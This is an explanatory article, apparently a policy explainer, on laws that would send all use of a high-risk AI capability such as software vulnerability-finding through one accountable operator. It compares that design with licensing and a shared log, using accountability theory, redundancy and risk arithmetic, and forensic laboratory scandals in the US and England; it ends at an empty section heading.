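# Single accountable operator mandates for high-risk AI capabilities

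## What is a single accountable operator mandate?

A single accountable operator mandate is a binding rule that sends all lawful use of a dangerous capability through one designated body, the operator, and holds that body accountable for every use. Governments have at times made similar arrangements outside AI, routing forensic testing, the supply of certain drugs or police face searches through one institution. In AI, the rule would cover a model capability that many people have good reason to want but a few could use to cause serious harm. The main alternative is licensing, in which several bodies may run the capability under common rules and report each use to a shared log.

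A mandate makes it illegal for anyone other than the operator to run the capability. By contrast, a company that decides to limit its best model to a few customers can reverse that decision next month, and the decision binds nobody else.

A single accountable operator mandate is a law that names one operator and forbids everyone else to run AI models with a given high-risk capability. One such capability is finding and exploiting flaws in software. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang look for the same flaws by much the same methods, but the team repairs them while the gang uses them to break in. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) describes the company's newest such model as trained to find flaws and confirm that an attacker could exploit them, while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported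 that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. If a mandate covered models of this strength, a bank that wanted one to check its payment software would have to bring the job to the named operator.

### Capability, model and company

A single accountable operator mandate would make one operator accountable for a high-risk AI capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as the tasks something can perform in specific conditions and how competently it can perform them. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. For example, finding exploitable flaws is a capability, GPT‑6 Cyber is a model, and OpenAI is a company.

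A model's capabilities are hard to separate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave selected organisations early use of a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the page for that programme, attributes the model's strength in security to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the holes in it. A government that wants to restrict flaw-finding therefore has to either restrict the whole model, including its harmless uses, or let people have the model with the dangerous part blocked. Anthropic takes the second course with its widely available models, whose safeguards block most security work. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals who pass a check get fewer blocks, in three tiers, so the same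 model, Claude Opus 5.5, is much less restricted for some users than for others.

One capability also appears in many models. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a model that is strong at finding flaws, and a third could appear as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Lawmakers can base a rule on a model, a use or a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare these three triggers and prefer the company. Their case against model triggers rests on California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger ones at coding. Use triggers target conduct directly, but legislators have to foresee the uses,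 and the rules can burden people who have little to do with the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. A company trigger, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, is easier to administer and goes out of date more slowly. It also covers risks that a model's properties don't reveal, such as careless handling of trade secrets.

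They also consider triggers based on dangerous properties, but are doubtful. Experts disagree about how to measure them. Worse, if discovering a dangerous property makes a developer subject to the rule, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

That objection applies directly to a single operator mandate, because the mandate is about a capability. A spending threshold could not replace a capability test, because a small firm with a good flaw-finding model would fall below it, and lawful use would no longer pass through one body. Someone therefore has to test models and decide which ones the mandate covers. For hacking skill, this looks more feasible than it did in 2025. Under US Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency labels a model a "covered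 frontier model" based on classified tests. The incentive not to look for the capability is harder to remove. A workable mandate would probably combine the triggers, using a capability test to identify the models and placing duties on whichever company holds them.

### Four jobs

The word "operator" suggests a single activity, but the bank's request involves at least four.

Somebody holds the capability, keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) on machines they control and protecting them from theft. Somebody authorises the use by checking that the bank is genuine and owns the software it wants tested. Somebody carries out the use by running the model on the code and securing the resulting list of flaws, which is itself dangerous. Somebody then audits the use by comparing the records with what happened and judging whether the decision was good.

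In practice, different bodies already do these jobs. Anthropic developed Mythos, but Glasswing participants could also use it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that a later version was available to verified government security teams on AWS GovCloud, an Amazon service for public bodies. In that arrangement, Anthropic built the model, Amazon hosts it and a public agency uses it. A government can also do the authorising. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that the US government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations in June 2026.

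Accountants have long separated jobs of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes "segregation of duties" among the common controls in its rulebook for agency managers, *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025). Different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets, so that no individual controls all of it. These duties closely match the four jobs, but GAO has in mind people inside one organisation. A single operator that divides the jobs among its own staff will probably catch a technician who scans a company's software as a favour to a friend, but it may well not catch a director who orders the scan, because everyone who could object works for the director.

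GAO also distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards. Authorising is preventive and auditing is detective. GAO tells managers to put prevention first. This order matters a good deal for software flaws, because an audit can't take back a list of flaws once an attacker has it.

### Four arrangements

People use phrases like "one gatekeeper" for several quite different divisions of these jobs.

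| Arrangement | Who holds the capability | Who authorises a use | Who carries it out | Who audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operator for everything | The operator | The operator | The operator | An outside auditor if the mandate names one; otherwise the operator checks itself |
| One authoriser over several operators | Each operator | The single authoriser | Whichever operator has the job | The authoriser or a separate auditor |
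| Licensed operators with a shared log | Each licensed operator | Each licensed operator, under common rules | The same licensed operator | An auditor who reads the shared log |
| A developer that restricts its own model by choice | The developer, often with cloud companies | The developer | Approved customers, on the developer's or a cloud company's machines | The developer, unless it invites someone in |

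The top row is the plainest form of the mandate. A law could let a court or a ministry authorise uses instead and still have a single accountable operator, because every use would still pass through one body. A law that lets several bodies run the capability does not create a single accountable operator. This is the second arrangement, and it is easy to mistake for the first because the applicant deals with only one body. If something goes wrong, the authoriser can say it never saw the scan run, the operator can say it had a permit, and each can blame the other.

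Under licensing, several operators share a single record. If a fraudster posing as the bank is refused by one operator and tries another, an auditor with access to the record can see both attempts, provided that operators must enter refusals as well as completed jobs.

The last row describes the access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for their security models. To a customer, these programmes can look just like the top row, since one company both has the model and decides who gets it. But the company's choice does not stop a competitor from offering the same capability on easier terms, and it does not by itself give outsiders the right to ask why one applicant got in and another didn't. Executive Order 14409 did not turn that choice into a mandate either, since its section on frontier models disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing.

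The "carries it out" column doesn't show who gives the model its instructions, which a mandate would have to specify. AI companies mostly provide structured access, meaning that people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights. The bank's engineers type the instructions, and the model runs on someone else's servers. A single operator could work the same way, or it could require its own staff to conduct every scan, as a laboratory does with samples. Having the operator's staff conduct the scans leaves far less room to argue about who did what, but it requires many more staff.

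### What makes an operator accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor has to face, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense of "accountable" is narrower than the common one, which often means little more than "responsible and well-behaved", and people can check whether it applies.

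Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He then replaces "sanctions" with the looser term "consequences" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs corrected. A consequence may be a fine or a ruined reputation, and it may come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

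Suppose the operator scans the payment software and the bank turns out to be an impostor. On Bovens's account, the operator is accountable if a specific body can demand the application and the reasons for approving it, question the people involved, and find that they got it wrong, and if the operator may then face consequences, such as a fine or the loss of its role.

Having only one operator supplies very little of this, but it does help by settling who the actor is. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people are involved in a decision that outsiders can't work out whom to blame. One way around it is to hold the whole organisation accountable for the outcome, which a mandate does by design. A developer, a cloud company and a customer can then no longer shift blame to one another.

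Publishing the log would not create the rest of the accountability relationship because, as Bovens points out, transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Approving requests in advance would not create it either. Bovens counts orders and directives as control, which is broader than accountability, and accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A ministry that signs off every scan is therefore authorising the operator's work, but has not yet held the operator to account for anything.

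Consequences may even be harder to impose on a sole operator. A regulator with five licensed operators can suspend one and send its customers to the other four. If it suspends the only one, every hospital and bank loses its lawful source of scans, so the operator may doubt that the regulator would do it. Making the operator a state agency doesn't solve this. Bovens noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies at least some immunity from criminal prosecution.

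### Terms for the benefits and the dangers

Auditability is how easily an outsider can establish from the records what was done, who did it and who authorized it. GAO's tests for data work well here. They require that every event is recorded, the details are correct, and every recorded event took place. For example, an auditor who picks the bank's March scan at random finds the application, the approval and the results in one file. The first test is the hardest to meet because if someone runs a scan without recording it, there is no entry to check.

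Consistency means that similar requests get similar answers. If two hospitals ask for the same scan in the same week, both get it. *Designing AI governance structures*, guidance for organisations from the University of Technology Sydney, says centralised decision-making brings consistency but warns of bottlenecks when one body makes every decision, so both hospitals may also have to wait. A consistent operator also repeats its mistakes, so a faulty method of checking who owns a piece of software affects every applicant. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once or corrupts every case a body handles.

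Capture means steering a public rule or body towards the interests of those it is supposed to govern, or of those who control it. For example, a large security firm might win seats on the operator's rules committee and have the entry requirements set so that its smaller competitors fail them.

Power becomes concentrated when one actor can do more without anyone else's consent, and this can happen without anyone bending a rule or acting dishonestly. For example, after a few years of honest work, the operator has a list of unpatched flaws in the software of most of the country's banks and hospitals, and the means to exploit them.

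## What should one operator improve or worsen in theory?

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that one powerful actor is easier to watch than several. He was defending a single US president against people who wanted an executive council, and wrote that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". The same argument could apply to a single AI operator, even though giving one operator that much power sounds like something to avoid.

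### Who gets the blame?

Hamilton's example was New York, where the governor shared power with a council only in appointing officials. When a bad appointment caused a scandal, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nomination, and voters couldn't tell who was at fault. Hamilton also doubted that a small group is safer than an individual. He argued that the public watches a lone officeholder more closely, and that ten people can easily conspire and have more influence together than any of them has alone. By this reasoning, five licensed operators in the same trade association might be more dangerous than one.

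The people in the New York story had to make one decision jointly, so it is a good argument against having one body issue permits and another run the scans. It is a much weaker argument against licensing, where the same operator approves the bank's scan, runs it and signs the entry in the shared log. Anyone who reads the entry knows whom to blame, however many other operators there are. Hamilton also counted secrecy among the advantages of having one person in charge, but secrecy does not help an auditor.

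The "problem of many hands" that Bovens describes goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) discusses an excuse that a licensed operator could easily make: if it hadn't approved the impostor, another operator would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would clear every operator in turn, leaving nobody responsible. A regulator could reject it too, but a sole operator couldn't make it at all, because no other operator could have approved the impostor.

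A mandate settles which organisation is responsible, but not who inside it is. Suppose a clerk accepted the impostor's forged papers, a manager had told the clerk to process fifty applications a day, and a director had cut the training budget. Thompson argues that if the law punishes only the organisation, it either treats all the members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He proposes adding more people with more precisely defined duties, in particular named overseers who must find and fix faults in how the organisation works, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers fail to do so. The overseers must be independent but also know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends inside.

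An outside inquiry doesn't always identify who was at fault. Thompson describes how the September 11 commission interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but declined to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

### Who pays for care?

Economists make a related argument about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss from a mistake. Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) studies how it arises in groups. Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) describe a team in which each member chooses how much effort to make and the others can see only the team's total output.

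For example, suppose five licensed operators have each scanned the same bank, and a list of its flaws leaks. Nobody can tell whose copy leaked, so the law divides the damages equally among them. Storing the list carefully costs an operator $1 million and reduces the total expected damages by $3 million. But the operator saves only a fifth of that, or $600,000, so none of the five does it. A sole operator would save the full $3 million and would pay for careful storage.

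The law could instead charge each of the five operators the full damages. Each would then save $3 million by taking care. But the total charge would be five times the harm, so someone outside the group would have to keep the surplus. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) calls this outsider a "budget breaker". Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that Holmstrom showed such a contract gets the right effort from members who are indifferent to risk but doesn't generally work for members who dislike risk. A small security firm that could go bankrupt over another operator's leak would probably dislike that risk a lot.

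A simpler solution is to make leaks traceable. If each operator's copy has its own hidden mark and the log shows who held which copy, each operator can be made to pay for its own leaks, and the team problem mostly disappears. A sole operator needs something similar for its employees, because they are also a team.

### Trying every gate

If one operator turns an impostor away, the impostor can try another. Suppose each of n operators wrongly approves the impostor's request with probability p, and their errors are independent. All n refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so an impostor who tries them all gets at least one approval with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, the chance of at least one approval is 2% with one operator, 9.6% with five and about 18% with ten.

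*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula for a situation without an impostor. Several well-meaning agents can each start something that affects everybody, and each does so if they think it will do more good than harm. Some overestimate the good and some underestimate it, but the most optimistic agent acts. This is called the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done it, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

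In the main numerical example, the true value of the initiative is −1, and each agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Licensed operators would face the same problem whenever the rules left a decision to their judgement. For example, if each could decide whether to scan a product without its maker's permission, the most permissive operator would in effect set the policy for everyone.

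To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest person may act. This works because only one person's judgement counts, as it would under a mandate. But they note that the rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased. A majority vote does better. With five voters and the same assumptions, the majority wrongly goes ahead only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for the tallest person. The curse is therefore a reason to stop operators from acting alone, but only a weak reason to let a single operator decide.

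Licensed operators can also protect themselves without voting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four agents who know about the curse should each demand a much higher estimate before acting than a lone agent would. In the impostor example, ten operators would be as safe as one if each reduced its error rate from 2% to 0.2%. More simply, every operator could check the shared log and respect any earlier refusal. The impostor would then have only one chance, as under a mandate, if the operators recognise the same request under a different name.

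A national mandate can't do this worldwide. If each country has its own sole operator, Bostrom and colleagues' argument applies between countries, and the most permissive country decides for all of them.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone acting against the majority view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites this history as evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better. They add that the curse could be real even if unilateral action has been good overall, because other pressures may have made people too timid. For a mandate, the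 objection matters most when a researcher wants to investigate the operator or its friends, since the researcher would need the operator's permission.

### Splitting the requests

A user can also avoid detection by splitting suspicious requests among operators. Suppose there are six licensed operators, and each raises an alarm when one user makes five suspicious requests. A user could make four to each operator, 24 in all, without setting off an alarm. A sole operator with the same rule would raise the alarm at the fifth request.

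Licensed operators with a shared log would also catch a user who splits requests among them. If all six operators log each request before running it, and the alarm counts entries from all of them, the user's fifth request sets it off wherever it is made. This benefit requires a single record, quick entry and a reliable way to tell that the requests come from the same user, but it doesn't require a single operator. A sole operator would also need a reliable way to identify users, because one person could split requests among six false names.

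The shared log doesn't have to be complete. If each of the twelve entries independently had a 50% chance of being forgotten, there would still be an 81% chance that the log would contain at least five. But if one operator deliberately recorded nothing, the user could take all twelve requests there. A dishonest sole operator could also record nothing, and there would be no competitor to report it.

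### What duplication is good for

The best-known defence of duplication in government is Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau describes an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. He argues that organisations can also be more reliable than their parts, and that adding a few parts can make failure much rarer.

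The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If two reviewers must both approve a request, and each independently fails to catch an impostor with probability p, the impostor gets through with probability p². If p is 2%, that is 0.04%, or one time in 2,500.

The trouble is that reviewers rarely make errors independently. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) make this point about engineering, where identical parts are cheap to design but can share a design error. Two reviewers might both rely on the same forged company register. Engineers write β for the share of errors with a common cause, and the chance that both reviewers approve the impostor is then approximately

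βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. With β = 10% and p = 2%, the chance that both reviewers fail is about 0.23%, nearly six times as high as for independent reviewers. The common cause contributes 0.2%, which adding reviewers can't reduce, so a third reviewer would barely help.

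Jones's figure is for technical systems, so relying on it for people would be unwise. Two reviewers who use the same AI model to check documents probably share far more than a tenth of their errors. At β = 50%, adding the second reviewer only halves what gets through, to 1%. Using different methods helps more than adding people. For example, one reviewer could check the register while the other telephones the bank.

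Shared errors, however, make it harder for an impostor to get through by trying every gate. If ten operators all make the same mistakes, an impostor refused by one will be refused by all. If half of all errors are shared, the chance of getting through at least one of ten gates falls from 18% to about 10%. Common rules can therefore make both shopping around and a second signature less useful.

Landau also argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error at all, and he wanted agencies to try competing strategies separately so that they could compare the results. It is hard to tell whether a sole operator that approves 70% of hospitals' requests is approving too many, but if four licensed operators each approve 70% and a fifth approves 95%, the auditor knows to examine the fifth. Holmstrom similarly found that competition between agents is useful only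 for the information it gives, an idea close to the economist Roger Koppl's case for rival forensic laboratories. An auditor can get some of this information from a sole operator by sending it fake applications, but that finds only the errors the auditor thought to test for.

Not all duplication has these benefits. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran notes that the US government had eighty-two programmes to improve teacher quality, and traces such overlap to congressional committees that protect their own jurisdiction. Several licensed operators might likewise exist only because several ministries each wanted one.

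### When extra checks backfire

Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work on duplication for ignoring how agencies react to one another. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) shows why these reactions matter. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe.

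An extra guard might be working for the terrorists. Sagan explains this kind of common-mode failure with aircraft engines. An extra engine keeps the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on 1% of flights and the plane can fly on one engine, adding a second engine cuts the crash rate from 1% of flights to 0.8%, but adding a third raises it to 1.2%.

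People also take less care when they know somebody else is checking. A second reviewer might sign because the first already has. But the effect would have to be large to make two reviewers worse than one. If the reviewers had a tenth of their errors in common, each one's error rate would have to rise from 2% to almost 11%.

Extra checks can also encourage people to take bigger risks. Sagan attributes the 1986 Challenger disaster partly to this. Managers worried that cold weather might stop a rubber seal on the space shuttle from working, but they went ahead with the launch because the seal had a backup, which the cold also affected.

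Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the danger depends heavily on the numbers one assumes. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead had each additional guard multiply individual effectiveness by 0.85. The guards' combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% before declining slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100%. Bunn found no public data showing which model is right. He added that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage.

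Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three effects and found that common-mode failure could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking made this worse, while overconfidence alone did not cause it. In the model, the number of guards grows but the capacity to supervise them stays the same, so infiltration becomes easier. The most useful lesson for licensing seems to be that a regulator that goes from two licensed operators to ten without hiring more inspectors may well end up with less control.

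### What happens to honest applicants?

Under a mandate, honest users whom the operator wrongly refuses have nowhere else to go. Suppose each operator wrongly refuses 20% of honest requests. If 1,000 hospitals had good reasons for a scan, a single operator would refuse 200 of them. With three licensed operators whose errors were independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the hospitals would be refused by all three, which is eight hospitals. If a tenth of each operator's wrong refusals had a cause common to all three, the number would be about 26.

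The table compares several ways to decide. It assumes that each review has a 2% chance of approving an impostor and a 20% chance of refusing an honest applicant, and that errors are independent.

| Who decides | Impostors approved | Honest applicants refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer, with no appeal | 2% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, who must both approve | 0.04% | 36% |
| Three operators, any of which can approve | 5.9% | 0.8% |
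| One reviewer, then one independent appeal | 4% | 4% |
| Three reviewers, by majority vote | 0.12% | 10.4% |

Requiring two signatures is very good at stopping impostors but also blocks more than a third of honest applicants. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where anyone can veto an initiative and so the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

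The majority vote is better than a single reviewer in both columns. It requires more reviews, but the third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree. A sole operator could use this method and also offer an appeal, but its reviewers might not be independent. If half of wrong refusals came from an influence shared by the first reviewer and the appeal reviewer, such as a cautious director, 11% of honest applicants would be refused both times instead of 4%.

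If a refusal in the licensed operators' shared log binds all of them, the impostor can't keep applying until one accepts, but the hospital can't get a second opinion either. A reasonable compromise would be to allow one more application and show the second operator why the first refused. If the second operator still judged independently, the results would be the same as with one reviewer and an appeal.

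### Which benefits require exclusivity?

A benefit justifies a single-operator mandate only if it would disappear with several licensed operators that followed the same rules, had clear responsibility for each use and checked a shared log before every approval. Otherwise, the benefit requires only common rules and records.

Catching a user who splits requests clearly depends on common rules and records rather than on having a single operator, and consistency mostly does too. Suppose two hospitals make the same request, and two reviewers decide independently, each with a 20% chance of refusing. The hospitals get the same answer 68% of the time, whether the reviewers work for one operator or for two. Requiring every reviewer to follow the same set of past decisions would raise that figure, and licensed operators could share such a set.

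Having fewer holders of the model's weights lowers the risk of theft. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1% with one holder and 9.6% with ten. A thief needs only one copy, and logging its use won't recover it. This is a reason to limit who holds the weights, but it doesn't require a single operator, because ten licensed operators could send their jobs to a model on one company's machines without having copies. And if the developer keeps its own copy, handing the model to a separate sole operator increases the number of holders from one to two.

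The argument doesn't apply to the lists of flaws that operators build up. Ten operators might suffer ten times as many thefts, but each theft would expose only about a tenth of the clients, so the expected number of exposed clients would be the same. With a single operator, thefts would be rarer, but one theft could expose every bank and hospital in the country at once.

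## What have centralised forensic laboratories shown?

Forensic laboratories examine physical evidence from crimes, such as drugs, blood, fingerprints and fired bullets. Few hold a legal monopoly, so most aren't single accountable operators in the strict sense. They come close in practice, because the police in any one place usually send each item to one laboratory and accept its answer. Roger Koppl, an economist who wants rival laboratories, calls this a "twofold monopoly" in *Organization economics explains many forensic science errors* (2010), because one laboratory examines the evidence and normally nobody else interprets the result.

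A defendant who disputes the result is at a disadvantage. The Reason Foundation, a US libertarian think tank, pointed out that the defence's expert often has to work from notes and photographs made by the person whose testimony is in dispute. Many crime laboratories also belong to the police, which Koppl thinks biases them towards the prosecution, sometimes without anyone noticing.

### Koppl's rival laboratories

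In 2005 Koppl proposed an alternative called "competitive self-regulation". Each jurisdiction would have several competing laboratories, and each piece of evidence would go to one, two or three of them, with both the number and the laboratories chosen at random. Chemists would not know whether a rival laboratory had part of the same sample, so anyone who skipped a test or tried to please a detective would risk being contradicted in court.

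Koppl's later presentation, *Reducing Error Rates*, sets out the rest of the design. The laboratories would be independent of the police, the prosecution and the defence. They would also use masking, which means hiding facts an examiner doesn't need. For example, a fingerprint examiner wouldn't know whether the case was a murder or a burglary. Because the laboratories would receive evidence at random, each should get a similar mix of cases and report similar results. If one returned far more inconclusive findings than the others, an officer of the court would look into how it works.

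Koppl would also separate testing from interpretation. He cites George Rodriguez, whom a Texas court convicted of rape after an analyst misread a properly conducted blood test. Each report would go to two scientists, one for the prosecution and one for the defence. Defendants who couldn't afford a scientist would choose one and pay with a government voucher. The laboratories would be private and run for profit, so that people could sue them and regulators could fine them.

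Duplicate examiners, like duplicate reviewers, help most when their errors are independent. Koppl stresses that a second opinion from the same laboratory often isn't independent. In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer uninvolved in the attack. Three of the bureau's top examiners agreed on the match, but those who checked it already knew the first examiner's answer.

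The rest of the case partly supports Koppl. The Spanish police, who had their own laboratory, doubted the match and traced the print to another man. But an outside examiner, appointed by a US court at the defence's request, agreed with the FBI. The two prints were similar, so an examiner with a different employer could make the same mistake.

Koppl answers the objection about cost by estimating what would happen if three independent examiners checked the fingerprints in every US felony case that went to trial, at an extra cost of $9 million a year. If examiners wrongly declare a match 2% of the time, he estimates that the checks would prevent 1,628 of 1,696 false convictions. Imprisoning the wrongly convicted costs $152 million a year on these assumptions, and he puts the net saving at $141 million (though $152 million minus $9 million is $143 million). If the error rate is 0.2%, there are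 170 false convictions costing $15 million, and the net saving falls to $6 million.

These calculations assume that the examiners err independently. At the 2% error rate, the checks would still save around $70 million more than they cost even if half of all errors were shared. At 0.2%, the checks would cost more than they saved once roughly 40% of errors were shared. Preventing a wrongful conviction is worth more than the prison costs it saves. But the laboratory pays for the tests and the prison service gets the savings, which may be one reason why laboratories have been slow to adopt the checks.

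Staffing is another constraint. Texas had only 72 licensed firearms examiners in January 2026, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), and training a new one takes two years. Koppl replies that only some cases would need repeat tests, and that laboratories serving several jurisdictions would benefit from their size. He accepts that some evidence isn't suitable for repeat testing, such as a trace of DNA that may be used up by the first test.

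### Failures inside the laboratories

The two largest US scandals happened in Massachusetts. Annie Dookhan was a chemist at the Hinton state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She admitted that for two or three years she had identified many drugs by sight but reported that she had tested them. She had also turned some negative samples positive by adding drugs to them. In 2017, the state's highest court dismissed 21,587 cases because of her misconduct.

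Her colleagues had noticed that she reported far more tests than anyone else, but managers took this as a sign of hard work. In June 2011, staff discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence store without signing for them. The state health department, which ran the laboratory, took months to tell prosecutors. Most of the story came out only after the state police took over the laboratory in July 2012 and questioned the staff.

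Sonja Farak worked in a smaller state drug laboratory in Amherst, where she used the laboratory's drugs for about eight years. She began with the pure samples that chemists keep for comparison and moved on to police evidence. A colleague exposed her in January 2013 after failing to find two samples of cocaine. State prosecutors at first treated her drug use as recent, although they held worksheets from her drug treatment that pointed to earlier use. They didn't give the worksheets to defence lawyers, and in 2017 a judge found that two former assistant attorneys general had committed a fraud on the court. Together, the two scandals led to the dismissal of more than 35,000 cases.

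Massachusetts therefore had two drug laboratories with long-running faults at the same time. Neither repeated the other's tests, so neither discovered the other's fault. Having several operators protects against a bad one only if somebody compares their work. Neither laboratory had accreditation, which is outside certification that a laboratory follows recognised standards.

Accreditation didn't prevent faulty DNA work at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the state's police laboratory and detective agency. Yvonne Woods tested DNA there for 29 years, and the bureau found missing or altered data in more than 1,000 of her cases. It said she had cut corners and deleted data but had not invented any matches. Colleagues had raised doubts about her work in 2014 and 2018, and in 2018 the bureau took her off casework for a while and then let her return. An intern working on a research project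 noticed the missing data in September 2023, and prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025.

Independence from the police did not prevent errors at Washington DC's forensic laboratory. The city set up its Department of Forensic Sciences in 2012 as an agency separate from the police, with a board of outside scientists to advise it. In 2015, the national accreditation board made it suspend DNA work after experts working for prosecutors criticised its methods. Its firearms examiners later wrongly concluded that one gun had fired the cartridge cases from the scenes of two 2015 killings.

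Outside experts hired by prosecutors found that mistake in 2020. Auditors later reported that the laboratory's managers had hidden conflicting conclusions by their own examiners. In April 2021, the board suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation and soon withdrew it. As a result, an inquiry that began with one prosecution stopped the laboratory from testing evidence for every criminal case in the city. The laboratory took more than two years to regain even part of its accreditation, and the Department of Forensic Sciences' *Science Advisory Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that an interim director was still in charge in November 2024.

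Washington does show that an outside body can suspend an area's only laboratory, a sanction that a regulator might hesitate to use against a sole operator. But the city could then send its evidence to federal and private laboratories. If a mandate had barred those laboratories from testing it, the accreditation board would have had to choose between tolerating the faults and halting prosecutions.

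### England and Wales close their central laboratory

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Service, a government-owned company, did much of the forensic work for the police. The government closed it in March 2012, saying the company was losing about £2 million a month. Private laboratories then competed for police contracts, and police forces did more of the work themselves.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the closure in 2011, chiefly because ministers had given too little thought to its effects on research and the courts. In 2013 it found that the government still had no proper strategy for forensic science. In 2019, a House of Lords committee described a system under extreme pressure, with falling budgets, no clear leadership and rapid growth in digital evidence. Police spending on outside laboratories had fallen by more than half in about ten years.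 The Forensic Science Regulator, the official who sets quality standards, warned the same year that the field had been in a precarious state.

Key Forensic Services, one of the main private providers, went into administration in January 2018, and police forces had to pay to keep it working on their cases. The other providers had little spare capacity to take on its customers, because they had all cut their prices to win contracts. This weakened the protection that having several operators should provide when one fails.

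The worst scandal involved Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester that tested blood for drugs. In January 2017 it told the police that staff might have manipulated data. The suspected changes, which dated back to 2013, made failed quality checks look like passes. More than 10,000 cases were in doubt, most of them for drug-driving. Other laboratories had to retest the samples on top of their ordinary work.

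Randox had accreditation, competitors and shareholders, and its clients could sue it. Koppl expected pressures like these to make private laboratories careful, but he thought it most important that laboratories check one another's results, and the English market left this out. Laboratories competed for police contracts on price and speed. The laboratory the police chose was normally the only one to test the sample, so in effect the government had replaced one large monopoly with several smaller ones.

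For the same reason, England's experience isn't much of a test of licensing with a shared log. A fair test would have needed a shared record and a regulator able to enforce standards from the start. The laboratories and police forces had no single record in which an auditor could compare their work, and the regulator couldn't compel anyone to follow the standards until a code made under a 2021 act of Parliament took effect in October 2023.

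### The plan for a national service

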